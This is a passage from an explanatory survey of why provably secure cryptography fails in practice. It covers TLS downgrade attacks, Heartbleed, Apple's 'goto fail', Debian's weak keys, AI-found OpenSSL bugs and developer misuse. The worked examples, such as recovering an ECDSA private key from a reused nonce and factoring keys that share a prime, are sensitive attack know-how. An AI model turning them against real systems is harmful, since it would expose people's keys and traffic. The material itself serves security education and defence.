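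The attacker must be within radio range and relay traffic between the device and the access point. The vulnerable devices were doing what the standard required. Windows and iOS largely escaped this version of the attack because they violated the standard by refusing a repeated message 3. On Linux and Android 6.0, a common Wi-Fi program erased the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested. When message 3 arrived again, the program installed a key of all zeros. The fix stopped devices from reinstalling a key already in use and did not require a new protocol.

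### Hash functions that behave too well

A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns data of any length into a short string that looks random. Many security proofs use the random-oracle model, which replaces the hash function with an oracle. The oracle gives a fresh random answer to every new question and the same answer to a repeated one. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed the model as a general method in 1993, and the security proof for OAEP uses it. Unlike the oracle, a real hash function is a short public program, which an attacker can copy into another program.

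In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed a signature scheme that is secure in the random-oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. In a simplified version, the signer runs the message as a program, with the message itself as input, and compares the output with the hash of the message. If they match, the signer reveals the secret key; otherwise, it signs normally. With a random oracle, an attacker has practically no chance of finding a program whose output matches the hash. With a real hash function, the attacker can submit the function's own code as the message, and the two will match.

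No engineer would build this signer, so the counterexample threatened no system in use. But it rules out a general theorem that schemes proved secure in the random-oracle model remain secure with a suitable real hash function. Proofs in that model have still held up well in practice, and Koblitz and Menezes consider them more reliable than proofs that ignore the structure of a group, such as Lindell's.

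*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) gives a more practical example. It attacks the Fiat-Shamir transform, which many blockchain systems use to prove that someone has carried out a long computation correctly. In an interactive proof, a verifier sends random challenges and a prover answers them. The transform replaces each challenge with a hash of the conversation so far, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone. The transform is secure in the random-oracle model. Earlier counterexamples used protocols designed to fail, but this paper attacks a standard one called GKR, after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum.

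In GKR, the verifier encodes a program's outputs as a polynomial and checks it at a random point r. Suppose the prover falsely claims that a program outputs 3 and 5, when it really outputs 7 and 8. The claimed outputs give the line 3 + 2r and the real ones give 7 + r. These lines meet only at r = 4, so a random challenge from a huge range would almost certainly expose the lie. But the attacker can write a program that contains the hash function. The program computes the challenge in advance and sets its real outputs so that the two lines meet at that point, and the verifier accepts the false claim.

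The attack relied on a contrived program, although the protocol itself was not contrived. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the situations "still highly contrived" and does not expect practical attacks to follow. The cryptographer Matthew Green is more worried about the use of ideal models. In *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), he warns that they sometimes create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in reality.

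The attack is a much smaller threat to a verifier who accepts only a few well-understood programs than to one who accepts programs from strangers. A verifier could block the attack by accepting only programs too simple to compute the hash function. But some blockchain systems use recursive proofs, in which a program checks other proofs, and checking them normally requires computing the hash function.

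## Why could attackers force TLS into weak modes, and did proofs fix TLS 1.3?

A security proof may cover a protocol's strongest option but not how two computers choose which option to use. In a downgrade attack, an attacker interferes with that choice so that the computers agree on a weaker version or option than the strongest one they both support. After a series of such attacks on TLS, its designers asked researchers to analyse the next version, TLS 1.3, before it was published.

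### How a browser and a server choose

Every TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which a client (such as a browser) and a server choose algorithms and agree on keys. Up to TLS 1.2, a typical handshake with Diffie-Hellman key exchange went as follows:

1. The client sends a random number and a list of the ciphersuites it supports. A ciphersuite is a named combination of algorithms for key exchange, encryption and authentication.
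2. The server picks a ciphersuite and sends its own random number. It also sends its certificate, which links its name to a public key.
3. The server picks a prime p, a base g and a secret number b. It sends p, g and gᵇ mod p, with a signature over these values and the two random numbers.
4. The client picks a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p. Both sides can now calculate gᵃᵇ mod p, from which they derive their keys.
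5. Each side sends a "Finished" message containing a MAC over the whole handshake as that side saw it.

If an attacker alters a message, the two sides see different handshakes and their MACs will not match. But the MAC key comes from the key exchange in steps 3 and 4, so an attacker who can steer both sides into a weak key exchange, and break it quickly enough, can forge the MACs that should have exposed the tampering.

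Most security proofs for such protocols considered one mode at a time, as Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues found in *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (2016). Others assumed that both parties allowed only secure modes, and still others covered a choice between modes without guaranteeing that the parties would get the one they preferred. None of these proofs ruled out downgrades on a server that offered both strong and weak key exchange and used the same signing key for both.

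Bhargavan and colleagues supplied the missing definition of downgrade security. It uses a function, Nego, that takes the two parties' settings and returns the mode they would choose without interference. A protocol is downgrade secure for a given pair of settings if an attacker has only a negligible chance of making the parties complete a handshake in any other mode. TLS 1.2 does not meet this definition in general.

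### Logjam

In the 1990s, American law restricted exports of strong cryptography. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 therefore included "export-grade" ciphersuites, which limited Diffie-Hellman primes to 512 bits. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers kept the old options. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019, updated from a 2015 paper) reports that 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular web domains supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

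Modern browsers never asked for these ciphersuites. In the Logjam attack, someone between the browser and the server asks on the browser's behalf:

| Message | What the sender sends | What the attacker delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Browser's list | Ordinary Diffie-Hellman and other options | Export-grade Diffie-Hellman only |
| Server's choice | Export-grade Diffie-Hellman | Ordinary Diffie-Hellman |
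| Server's signed values | A 512-bit prime, g and gᵇ mod p | The same, unchanged |

The browser finds the signature valid. The signature covers the random numbers and the Diffie-Hellman values but not the ciphersuite, and the export-grade message has the same format as the ordinary one. The browser therefore treats the 512-bit prime as the server's normal choice.

The attacker now has to find b from gᵇ mod p, a problem known as the discrete logarithm. This is easy with tiny numbers. If p = 23, g = 5 and the server sends 8, the attacker can try each exponent in turn and find that 5⁶ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, so b = 6. For a 512-bit prime, the best known algorithm needs a huge calculation, but almost all of it depends only on p. An attacker can do that part once and reuse the results against every server with the same prime. Two primes accounted for 92.3% of the vulnerable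 sites, because popular server software came with them built in.

Adrian and colleagues spent a week on the calculation for each of these primes, using 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for the early stages. They could then break a key exchange in a median of 70 seconds. Browsers usually time out sooner, but they could keep a Firefox connection open indefinitely by sending harmless warning messages. Some servers also reused b for many connections, so an attacker who broke one connection could attack later ones without delay. With b, the attacker can calculate the session keys, forge the server's Finished message, and read or change everything that follows.

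Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. Longer primes can also be weaker when servers share them, even without a downgrade. Adrian and colleagues estimated that hardware costing about $13 million could do the preparatory work for one 1,024-bit prime in a year. At the time of their 2015 scans, doing that work for the most useful prime would have let an eavesdropper read connections to about 18% of popular HTTPS sites.

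### FREAK and the skipped messages

Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol, while FREAK, also from 2015, needed a bug in the client's software. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found the bug by sending TLS messages in the wrong order (*A Messy State of the Union*, 2017, first published in 2015).

A program's state machine tracks which messages have arrived and which may come next. The TLS standards gave a message sequence for each kind of handshake, but left programmers to combine them. Suppose one ciphersuite requires message A and then B, and another requires C and then D. A programmer may write code that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. This code handles both ciphersuites, but it also accepts A followed by D, a protocol that nobody designed or proved secure. If C contained the server's signature, a client that accepts A and then D has not authenticated the server.

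The researchers generated sequences of handshake messages in which only the last message was wrong. It came too early, belonged to a different kind of handshake, or repeated an earlier message, so a correct program should reject it. They tested eight libraries, including their own verified library, miTLS, and found serious flaws in six.

| Library | Failed tests as client | Failed tests as server |
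|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 3 of 83 | 6 of 94 |
| GnuTLS | 0 of 83 | 2 of 94 |
| SecureTransport (Apple) | 3 of 83 | – |
| NSS (Firefox) | 9 of 83 | – |
| Java | 6 of 71 | 46 of 94 |
| Mono | 32 of 35 | 34 of 38 |
| CyaSSL | 19 of 41 | 20 of 47 |

Not every failure was exploitable, but some were disastrous. An attacker could impersonate PayPal to a Java client by sending PayPal's certificate, which is public, and then the Finished message, skipping the signed key exchange and the message that turns on encryption. Without a key exchange, the client checked the Finished message with an empty key, which the attacker could use too. It then accepted unencrypted data as if it came securely from PayPal. Mono and CyaSSL servers had a similar flaw that let clients log in with someone else's certificate by skipping the signature that proves ownership.

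FREAK used an unexpected message instead of a missing one. In ordinary RSA key exchange, the client encrypts a secret with the public key in the server's certificate. In the export-grade version, the server sends an extra message containing a signed, temporary 512-bit RSA key. Clients built on OpenSSL, SecureTransport and several other libraries accepted it even when they had requested ordinary RSA, and encrypted the secret with the weak key instead of the strong one.

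An attacker could factor a 512-bit key within hours on rented computers. Many servers kept the same temporary key for days, so the attacker had time to factor it and then use it in attacks. More than 25% of HTTPS servers still supported export-grade RSA, and most mobile browsers were vulnerable. The existing proofs for RSA key exchange covered the design of TLS, but not a client that accepted messages from two kinds of handshake at once.

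### POODLE and DROWN

POODLE, the attack on SSL 3.0's padding, exploited browsers that retried a failed connection with an older version of the protocol. An attacker could block each attempt until the browser tried SSL 3.0. The Finished messages gave no protection, because the attacker had not altered the handshake that succeeded.

The 2016 DROWN attack worked even when the victim's browser used only modern TLS. The attacker recorded a connection that used RSA key exchange, then found a server that still accepted SSL 2.0 with the same RSA key. That server's replies served as an oracle like Bleichenbacher's, which could be used to decrypt the recording. A company could expose its website this way through an old mail server that shared the website's key.

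### Analysing TLS 1.3 before its release

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standards, had usually repaired the protocol after each attack. When it began work on TLS 1.3 in 2014, it asked academics to analyse the drafts, as Blanchet recounts in *TLS 1.3 Verification* (2017). It published the standard in 2018, after 28 drafts.

TLS 1.3 dropped CBC and RSA key exchange. It also made the server sign the whole handshake up to that point, including the client's list of cipher suites and the server's choice. This stops Logjam's substitution, because the client would detect that the server had signed a different list. An attacker who breaks one key exchange still lacks the server's long-term key, which is needed to forge a new signature.

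Researchers used several kinds of proof. *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues, 2021) completed a series of pen-and-paper proofs that began with the early drafts of TLS 1.3. CryptoVerif, a software tool, helps construct similar game-based proofs. Tamarin and ProVerif use a symbolic model, which treats encryption and signatures as perfect. In this model, the attacker cannot decrypt anything without the key but can intercept, replay and recombine messages from any number of connections, so symbolic tools are good at finding attacks that mix several handshakes.

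Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, found such an attack with Tamarin. They first proved that draft 10 met its main goals. They then added a feature that the IETF was planning, which lets a server ask for the client's certificate after the handshake. The attack also involves pre-shared keys, which let two parties who have connected before reconnect without exchanging certificates again. It works as follows:

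1. Alice connects to Charlie, the attacker, who connects to Bob's server. Each pair stores a different pre-shared key.
2. Alice reconnects to Charlie, who reconnects to Bob at the same time. Charlie passes Alice's random number to Bob and Bob's to Alice, so that the two handshakes match except for their Finished messages.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires a client certificate. Bob requests one, and Charlie forwards the request to Alice.
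4. Alice signs a hash of her handshake with Charlie. The hash leaves out the Finished messages, so it is the same for both connections. Charlie sends the signature to Bob, who now believes that Charlie is Alice.

Draft 11 added the Finished message to the data the client signs. Someone had already suggested this change, but the IETF's working group had not realised that security depended on it.

Bhargavan and colleagues found a different problem in draft 10. Servers would keep supporting TLS 1.2 for years, so an attacker could make both sides use it by altering the client's first message or by blocking connections until the client fell back. The attacker could then carry out an attack such as Logjam. In some cases, an attacker could also influence the choice of Diffie-Hellman group, because the handshake hash restarted whenever the server asked the client to try again.

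Draft 11 fixed the last problem by continuing the hash. To prevent the version downgrades, the researchers and the IETF relied on the server's signature, which covers its random number even in TLS 1.2. A server that supports TLS 1.3 now puts a marker in that number whenever it agrees to an older version. A client that also supports TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it finds the marker, which shows that someone has interfered. An attacker who removes the marker invalidates the signature. In the final standard, the marker is eight bytes long and begins with the letters "DOWNGRD".

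Bhargavan and colleagues proved that a marker of this kind works. If 24 bytes of the server's number remain random, an attacker's advantage over n connections is at most

n²/2¹⁹³ + terms for breaking the hash functions and forging signatures

For 2⁴⁰ connections, about a trillion, the first term is 2⁻¹¹³. The theorem assumes that all key exchanges use Diffie-Hellman and that no server uses the same RSA key for signing and encryption. These conditions matter because a TLS 1.2 server using RSA key exchange does not sign its random number. In 2018 Eyal Ronen and colleagues showed how to exploit this exception. They found that seven of nine TLS libraries had cache leaks that could serve as RSA decryption oracles, and described how an attacker could downgrade a TLS 1.3 connection and decrypt its secret before the browser gave up. The attacker would have to run a program on the server's own machine,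 and might need several servers that shared a key.

### What the later proofs covered

Drafts of TLS 1.3 changed so often that an analysis could be out of date within months. In *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues built a new Tamarin model for draft 21, published in 2017. The work took about three months, and one of the proofs was almost a million lines long. They also annotated the text of the standard to show which parts they had modelled, so that readers could check how the model differed from the standard.

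The model covered six of the eight security properties promised in the draft. It could not fully address downgrades because it treated all cryptography as perfect and left out older versions of TLS. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi had included weak algorithms and TLS 1.2 in their ProVerif model of draft 18, but left out client authentication after the handshake.

The Tamarin analysis also showed that a client cannot tell whether a server has accepted its certificate. Suppose a server stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. If the server rejects a client's certificate without notifying the client, the client may send confidential data that ends up in the log. The working group decided not to change this and left applications to confirm the client's status. The standard also leaves applications to deal with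 replays of "early data", which a returning client can send with its first message to save time.

### Selfie

In 2019, less than a year after the TLS 1.3 standard appeared, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack that the proofs had missed. It applies when two computers use a pre-shared key that they received outside TLS, for example from an administrator, and each can act as both client and server.

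Suppose Alice's computer connects to Bob's to store a backup, using a key that only those two computers have. Alice's computer is also running a server with the same key, and an attacker sends the client's messages straight back to that server. The server answers correctly, and the attacker returns its answers to the client. The client accepts them as Bob's, since no other computer should have the key, and Alice's computer stores the backup on itself instead of on Bob's. The attacker never learns the key and cannot read the data, but has broken the guarantee that each side is connected to the computer it was meant to reach. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack with OpenSSL.

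Nadim Kobeissi (2019), in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3*, explains how the ProVerif and CryptoVerif analyses missed the Selfie attack. The symbolic ProVerif model counted authentication as correct if the other party was any legitimate holder of the key, including the client itself. The CryptoVerif model assumed that each key belonged to one client and one server with fixed roles, which prevents Selfie, but the standard did not require this.

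Kobeissi argues that the attack has little practical importance, since most programs would fail quickly if they connected to themselves. The researchers had concentrated on far more damaging attacks, such as Logjam, and had stated which situations they covered. This is a fair defence of their priorities, but an engineer who followed the standard could not have known about a condition that appeared only in the model. Drucker and Gueron recommended using certificates alongside pre-shared keys, or never sharing a key between more than one client and one server. The IETF has since standardised a way to derive separate keys from a shared one, which can tie each key to the identities and roles of the two parties.

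### TLS 1.3 since its release

The main design has held up well. *It Takes a Village* (2025), a paper about formal specifications for protocols, counts TLS among the success stories of formal analysis. *LURK-T* (2025), which proposes keeping servers' private keys on a separate machine, updates the draft 18 ProVerif model to the final standard. The old model did not encrypt some handshake messages that the standard encrypts. After this was corrected, ProVerif confirmed that the original security properties still held.

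Many of the serious problems in TLS 1.3 software have been implementation flaws. In 2020 GnuTLS, which had done best in the 2015 tests of established libraries, turned out to be protecting its reconnection data with a predictable key until the server first changed keys, so attackers could impersonate TLS 1.3 servers to returning clients. The same year, researchers found that wolfSSL, formerly CyaSSL, accepted TLS 1.3 handshakes in which the server had never proved its identity. In 2022 wolfSSL's developers fixed another flaw, which let a client skip the signature that proves ownership of a certificate. CyaSSL had the same flaw in its handling of the older protocol in 2015.

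## How did Heartbleed and "goto fail" get past sound cryptography?

The flaws in GnuTLS and wolfSSL were in code that carries out cryptographic steps. Bugs in more ordinary code can do as much damage, because a security proof assumes that the surrounding program keeps keys secret, acts on the result of every check and chooses keys at random. Heartbleed broke the first assumption, Apple's "goto fail" bug the second, and a bug in Debian's version of OpenSSL the third.

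### Heartbleed

In March 2012 OpenSSL released support for Heartbeat, a small addition to TLS that lets either side of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends some data and states its length, and the other side sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the amount of data that had arrived.

| Data sent | Stated length | What a vulnerable server returned |
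|---|---|---|
| bird | 4 | bird |
| bird | 500 | bird, then the 496 bytes that came after it in the server's memory |

The length field is two bytes long, so a single request could return up to about 64 kilobytes. Those bytes might include passwords, other users' messages or the server's private key. OpenSSL fixed the bug with a check that discards any request whose stated length is too large for the data it contains.

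The attacker did not have to break any encryption, and no oracle in the usual security games returns the contents of a server's memory. Websites did not need Heartbeat. It was mainly useful for DTLS, since ordinary TLS runs over TCP, which can already detect a lost connection. But OpenSSL included it by default, and operators could only remove it by recompiling the library.

### How quickly websites recovered

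OpenSSL announced Heartbleed on 7 April 2014. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable. They began scanning two days after the announcement, when many sites had already installed the fix, so they had to infer how many had been vulnerable before. The upper limit of about 55% comes from their finding that 60% of HTTPS sites supported Heartbeat and 91% of those ran web server software known to be affected. For the lower limit, they used older data on sites that supported TLS 1.1 or 1.2, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as Heartbeat.

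The largest sites reacted fastest. Only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable after 22 hours, and all of the top 500 had installed the fix within two days. Across the top million, 11% of HTTPS sites were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after almost two months. These figures are slightly too low because a bug in the researchers' scanner recorded a server as safe whenever a test timed out. When the researchers wrote to the operators of still-vulnerable servers, the rate of patching rose by 47%.

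Dumitraș (2014) cites a measurement in which the first attempts to exploit Heartbleed came 21.5 hours after the announcement. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of earlier attacks in traffic recorded at four sites, though this cannot rule out attacks elsewhere.

Installing the fix stopped the leak, but anyone who had already copied a site's private key could still impersonate the site. Operators therefore also had to create a new key, get a new certificate for it, and publicly revoke the old certificate. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% installed the fix within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that replaced them, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. These sites had been slow to react from the start, but Dumitraș and colleagues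 found a similar problem in a broader sample, in which over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been reissued three weeks after the announcement.

### Apple's extra line

In February 2014, two months before Heartbleed, Apple disclosed a bug in the TLS software of its phones and computers. Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, trace it to a single repeated line, probably a slip in copying and pasting. In simplified form, the code did this:

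```
if (adding data to the hash fails)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if (finishing the hash fails)
    goto fail;
check the signature;
fail:
    return the error code;
```

The instruction "goto fail" makes the program jump to the line marked "fail", and it appeared twice in a row after an "if". In the C language, an "if" without curly brackets controls only the next instruction, regardless of indentation. The first "goto fail" therefore ran only after an error, while the second ran every time. As a result, the program skipped the signature check and, because no earlier step had failed, returned the code for "success".

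The skipped check should have verified the server's signature on its key-exchange values. An attacker between a phone and a website could therefore send the website's real certificate with their own key-exchange values and an invalid signature, and the phone would accept them. The bug lasted more than a year.

Connections to genuine servers worked normally, so everyday use did not reveal the problem. A tester would have had to send a bad signature and check whether the client rejected it. Lazar and colleagues note that such tests are hard to devise in general, because cryptographic bugs rarely crash a program and may appear only with carefully constructed input. But this bug could have been found without a test, because the code between the second "goto fail" and the "fail" label could never run, and the Clang compiler has an optional warning for unreachable code.

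Test cases can also all miss the same bug. The password library crypt_blowfish packed characters into 32-bit numbers, eight bits at a time. If a character's first bit was 1, as in many accented letters, C could treat it as a negative number and fill the 24 bits in front of it with 1s, wiping out the characters already there. This made passwords easier to crack. Many published test cases contained only plain English letters, which never start with a 1 bit. Lazar and colleagues list three bugs, from 1996, 2011 and 2012, that tests missed for this reason.

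### Debian's predictable keys

Programs create keys with a random number generator, which expands a short, unpredictable seed into as many random-looking bits as they need. A maintainer of Debian, a popular version of Linux, edited the code that seeded OpenSSL's generator. According to Lazar and colleagues, the code read uninitialised memory, and the maintainer wanted to silence the warnings this triggered in Valgrind, the debugging tool that TIMECOP later adapted.

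The edit left the generator with very little unpredictable input. When the bug was discovered in 2008, Debian systems had been choosing their keys from a few hundred thousand possibilities, according to Durumeric and colleagues. That is roughly 2¹⁸, compared with 2¹²⁸ for a 128-bit AES key. An attacker could generate every possible key in advance and look up the one that matched a given server.

The IND-CPA game starts with a randomly chosen key, so its guarantees do not apply to a key from a short list. Encryption and signatures still worked correctly on the affected machines, and a single weak key looked no different from a strong one. In 2014 Lazar and colleagues knew of no effective technique for preventing this kind of mistake.

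Updating the software did not secure existing keys. Durumeric and colleagues compared their data with scans from 2008 and found that operators patched Heartbleed faster than they had replaced Debian's weak keys, but replaced certificates more slowly than they had after the Debian bug. They suggest operators felt less urgency because Heartbleed might not have exposed their keys, whereas every affected Debian key was certainly compromised.

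### How common are such bugs?

Lazar and colleagues examined flaws published between January 2011 and May 2014 in the CVE database, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. They took the 337 entries tagged "Cryptographic Issues" and excluded 68, mostly because the flaw could only crash or block a service or because the entry gave too little information. They sorted the other 269 by where the mistake was:

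| Location of the mistake | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic primitives, such as AES or Diffie-Hellman | 7 | 3% |
| Libraries for protocols such as TLS | 39 | 14% |
| Applications that use cryptography | 223 | 83% |

The application flaws were mostly errors by developers who were not cryptographers, such as failing to check certificates or to encrypt at all. Only one of the 269 flaws was a memory leak, but the sample probably undercounts memory errors like Heartbleed because they usually get a different tag. The table also counts a bug in one small app the same as a bug in a library that thousands of programs use.

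For *Cryptography in the Wild*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2024) collected vulnerabilities in all widely used cryptographic libraries from a national database, the projects' own records and mailing lists. In libraries written in C and C++, memory errors caused or worsened 48.4% of the vulnerabilities. Across all libraries, 27.5% were problems of cryptographic design or implementation and another 19.4% were side channels. More than a third of the vulnerabilities were in code for SSL and TLS.

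The memory figure covers only C and C++ libraries, so it can't be added to the other two. It also includes flaws that a memory error merely made worse. Memory-safe languages prevent most memory errors, but they would not have prevented "goto fail" or Debian's bug.

Both studies count only flaws that somebody found and published, which favours popular software and kinds of bug that are easy to look for. Neither shows how likely a particular system is to fail, or how much harm each kind of flaw does. But in both studies, most of the flaws lie outside the algorithms that security proofs describe. Similarly, of the serious vulnerabilities that OpenSSL had documented by 2014, Durumeric and colleagues attribute two to protocol weaknesses and the rest to implementation errors.

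### AI systems that find bugs in OpenSSL

An AI system belonging to the security company AISLE found all twelve of the new vulnerabilities that OpenSSL published on 27 January 2026, and AISLE's researchers then confirmed each one. In a statement quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, the company also says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received 2025 catalogue numbers.

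The most serious of the twelve let an attacker write past the end of a buffer, whereas Heartbleed let an attacker read past it. When OpenSSL read certain encrypted messages, it copied the nonce into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. An attacker could send an overlong nonce and overwrite the memory after the buffer, which might crash the program or let the attacker run code on the machine. OpenSSL copied the nonce before checking the message's authentication tag, so the attacker did not need a key.

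OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, the project's list for one of its supported versions, contains 65 flaws published in 2026 up to 17 November. The credits for 25 of them name AISLE, Anthropic or Anthropic's AI model Claude. This is only a rough measure of what AI found, because most of the Anthropic credits name an employee but not the method used, and other finders may have used AI without mentioning it. OpenSSL rated 53 of the 65 flaws as low severity and three as high. AISLE found one of the three, and OpenSSL's June advisory (OpenSSL, 2026) credits another to Thai Duong, one of the researchers behind BEAST, working with Claude and Anthropic.

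Several of the 2026 flaws repeat older mistakes:

- **A skipped check.** For two authenticated encryption modes, AES-SIV and AES-GCM-SIV, OpenSSL did not compute the expected tag if a program skipped the decryption step for an empty message. The expected tag stayed at all zeros, so with AES-GCM-SIV an attacker could forge an empty message, with any unencrypted header, by sending a tag of zeros.
- **A typing error.** When a certificate authority replaced its main key, OpenSSL should have used the old certificate to verify the new one. A typo put the wrong certificate into the check and made it ineffective. Exploiting this required credentials that few attackers would have.
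- **A padding oracle.** Two functions for decrypting messages could reveal whether RSA padding was valid, 28 years after Bleichenbacher's attack. OpenSSL knew of no application that exposed this to remote attackers.
- **A memory leak.** If OpenSSL had to resend a DTLS message while it was part-way through sending another, it could start reading from the wrong position and send the other side unrelated data from memory. This was the third high-severity flaw, and its credit names neither AISLE nor Anthropic.

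Anthropic's Alex Gaynor reported the first three of these. Many of the year's other flaws also affected much older versions of OpenSSL, so the long list partly reflects more thorough searching rather than a sudden decline in the code's quality.

Different teams often find the same bug. Four people separately reported one flaw to OpenSSL between March and May 2026. AISLE reported another on 6 January, and Anthropic reported it 63 days later. Google and the security firm Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed independently within two weeks of each other. Attackers with similar tools could also find such flaws, possibly before a fix exists. The Heartbleed scans suggest that many servers would remain exposed for weeks after a fix became available.

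## Why do developers misuse sound cryptography?

Most of the flaws that Lazar and colleagues examined were in applications that use cryptography, not in the libraries they call. Many of these flaws are misuse, in which the developer breaks a condition that a security proof assumes, such as a random key or a nonce that never repeats. The program usually still works, because a message encrypted with a repeated nonce decrypts correctly and a signature made with one passes verification.

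### Two signatures with the same nonce

ECDSA, the signature scheme in the YubiKey attack, fails completely if a signer uses a nonce twice. Like Bluetooth pairing, it uses points on an elliptic curve. All users share a starting point P, and n copies of P add up to the point at infinity. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point dP. To sign a message, the signer:

1. hashes the message to get a number h;
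2. picks a random nonce k;
3. calculates r, the x-coordinate of the point kP;
4. finds the number s for which k × s = h + r × d (mod n).

The signature consists of r and s, and anyone can compute h from the message, so the equation in step 4 has two unknowns, k and d. A second signature adds another equation but also another unknown, its own nonce.

If the signer reuses k for two messages, the attacker has two equations in two unknowns, k and the private key. For example, on the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, the point P = (5, 1) has order n = 19. If the private key is 7 and the signer uses k = 5 for both messages, r is 9 both times because 5P = (9, 16), and the attacker can see from the matching values that k was repeated.

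| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Hash h | 8 | 5 |
| Signature (r, s) | (9, 18) | (9, 6) |
| Equation (mod 19) | 18k = 8 + 9d | 6k = 5 + 9d |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 12k = 3 (mod 19). The solution is k = 5, because 12 × 5 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 19. The second equation then becomes 30 = 5 + 9d (mod 19), so 9d = 6 (mod 19) and the private key d is 7. Real keys have about 256 bits, but a computer still solves the equations almost instantly. The attacker never has to work out k from kP, the hard problem that ECDSA's security depends on.

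The PlayStation 3 ran only software that carried Sony's signature. In December 2010 a group of hackers called fail0verflow announced that Sony had made the mistake of using the same nonce for every signature, which allowed them to calculate a private key and sign their own software.

### Repeated nonces in AES-GCM

A repeated nonce in AES-GCM gives two messages the same stream of pseudorandom bits, as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. It also exposes the secret that protects messages from forgery. For a one-block ciphertext C with no unencrypted header, the authentication tag is

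tag = (C × H²) ⊕ (L × H) ⊕ M

Here H is a secret that depends only on the key, L encodes the message length, and M is a mask that depends on the key and nonce. The multiplication follows special rules for 128-bit blocks. If two such messages have the same nonce, L and M cancel out:

tag₁ ⊕ tag₂ = (C₁ ⊕ C₂) × H²

The attacker can see everything here except H, so they can solve for it. Longer messages give a more complicated equation, but it usually has only a few possible solutions. With H, the attacker can forge messages. In 2016, Hanno Böck and colleagues scanned the internet and found 184 HTTPS servers that repeated nonces in AES-GCM.

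### Keys that share a prime

Keys also have to be random, and the Debian bug broke this condition. In 2012 Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues searched the whole internet for weak keys (*Mining Your Ps and Qs*). Their scan found 29 million machines that accepted HTTPS connections and 23 million that accepted SSH.

If the RSA keys of two machines share one of their secret primes, anyone can find that prime by computing the greatest common divisor of the two public numbers. For example, 143 and 187 have the greatest common divisor 11, which gives 143 = 11 × 13 and 187 = 11 × 17. At realistic sizes nobody can factor either number alone, but the common divisor is still easy to compute.

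Heninger and colleagues found that 0.75% of TLS certificates shared keys because of poor randomness, and suspected that the same faulty software had produced another 1.70%. They computed RSA private keys for 0.5% of HTTPS hosts. They also recovered private keys for DSA, an older relative of ECDSA, from 1.03% of SSH hosts, because the nonces in those hosts' signatures were not random enough.

Nearly all the vulnerable machines were devices such as routers and firewalls, according to the team's summary, *Widespread Weak Keys in Network Devices*. These often generate their keys when first switched on, before they have gathered much unpredictable data, and they lack many of a PC's sources of randomness. The team notified 54 manufacturers. Linux's developers also fixed a flaw that had contributed to the problem, as Hastings, Fried and Heninger report in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network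 Devices*. In *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices*, the security company Bitsight later compared random samples of 10 million RSA keys from different years. The number that shared a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to just over 1,200 in 2021, and most of the remaining keys were on old devices already known to be vulnerable.

### Android apps and skipped certificate checks

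Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, checked 11,748 apps from Google's app store that used cryptography. Their tool, CryptoLint, traced the inputs of each cryptographic call back through the program to see where they came from. It looked for violations of six rules:

- Do not encrypt in ECB mode.
- Use a random starting value for CBC.
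- Do not write encryption keys into the program.
- Do not use a constant salt, the value that a program mixes with a password to stop attackers from preparing their guesses in advance.
- When turning a password into a key, repeat the hash at least 1,000 times to slow down guessing.
- Do not start a random number generator from a fixed seed.

CryptoLint found that 10,327 of the apps, or 88%, broke at least one rule. One cause was that Android's standard library defaulted to ECB when a developer asked for "AES" without naming a mode. ECB fails the basic IND-CPA game after one query.

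Breaking a rule does not always make an app vulnerable. In *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022), Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues noted that studies reporting misuse in 87% to 96% of such apps had not examined how valid or severe their findings were. Researchers testing another tool took apart 28 flagged apps by hand and found 14 vulnerable to attack (Help Net Security, *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*).

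In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested whether programs other than web browsers checked a server's certificate when opening a TLS connection. They confirmed every flaw they reported by experiment. Many programs accepted a certificate that the tester had signed, or a genuine certificate for a different website. An attacker between the program and the server could then read and change all the traffic on the connection. The vulnerable programs included Amazon's and PayPal's payment software for online shops and Chase bank's Android app. Anyone running a malicious Wi-Fi access point could steal the passwords of Chase customers who used the app.

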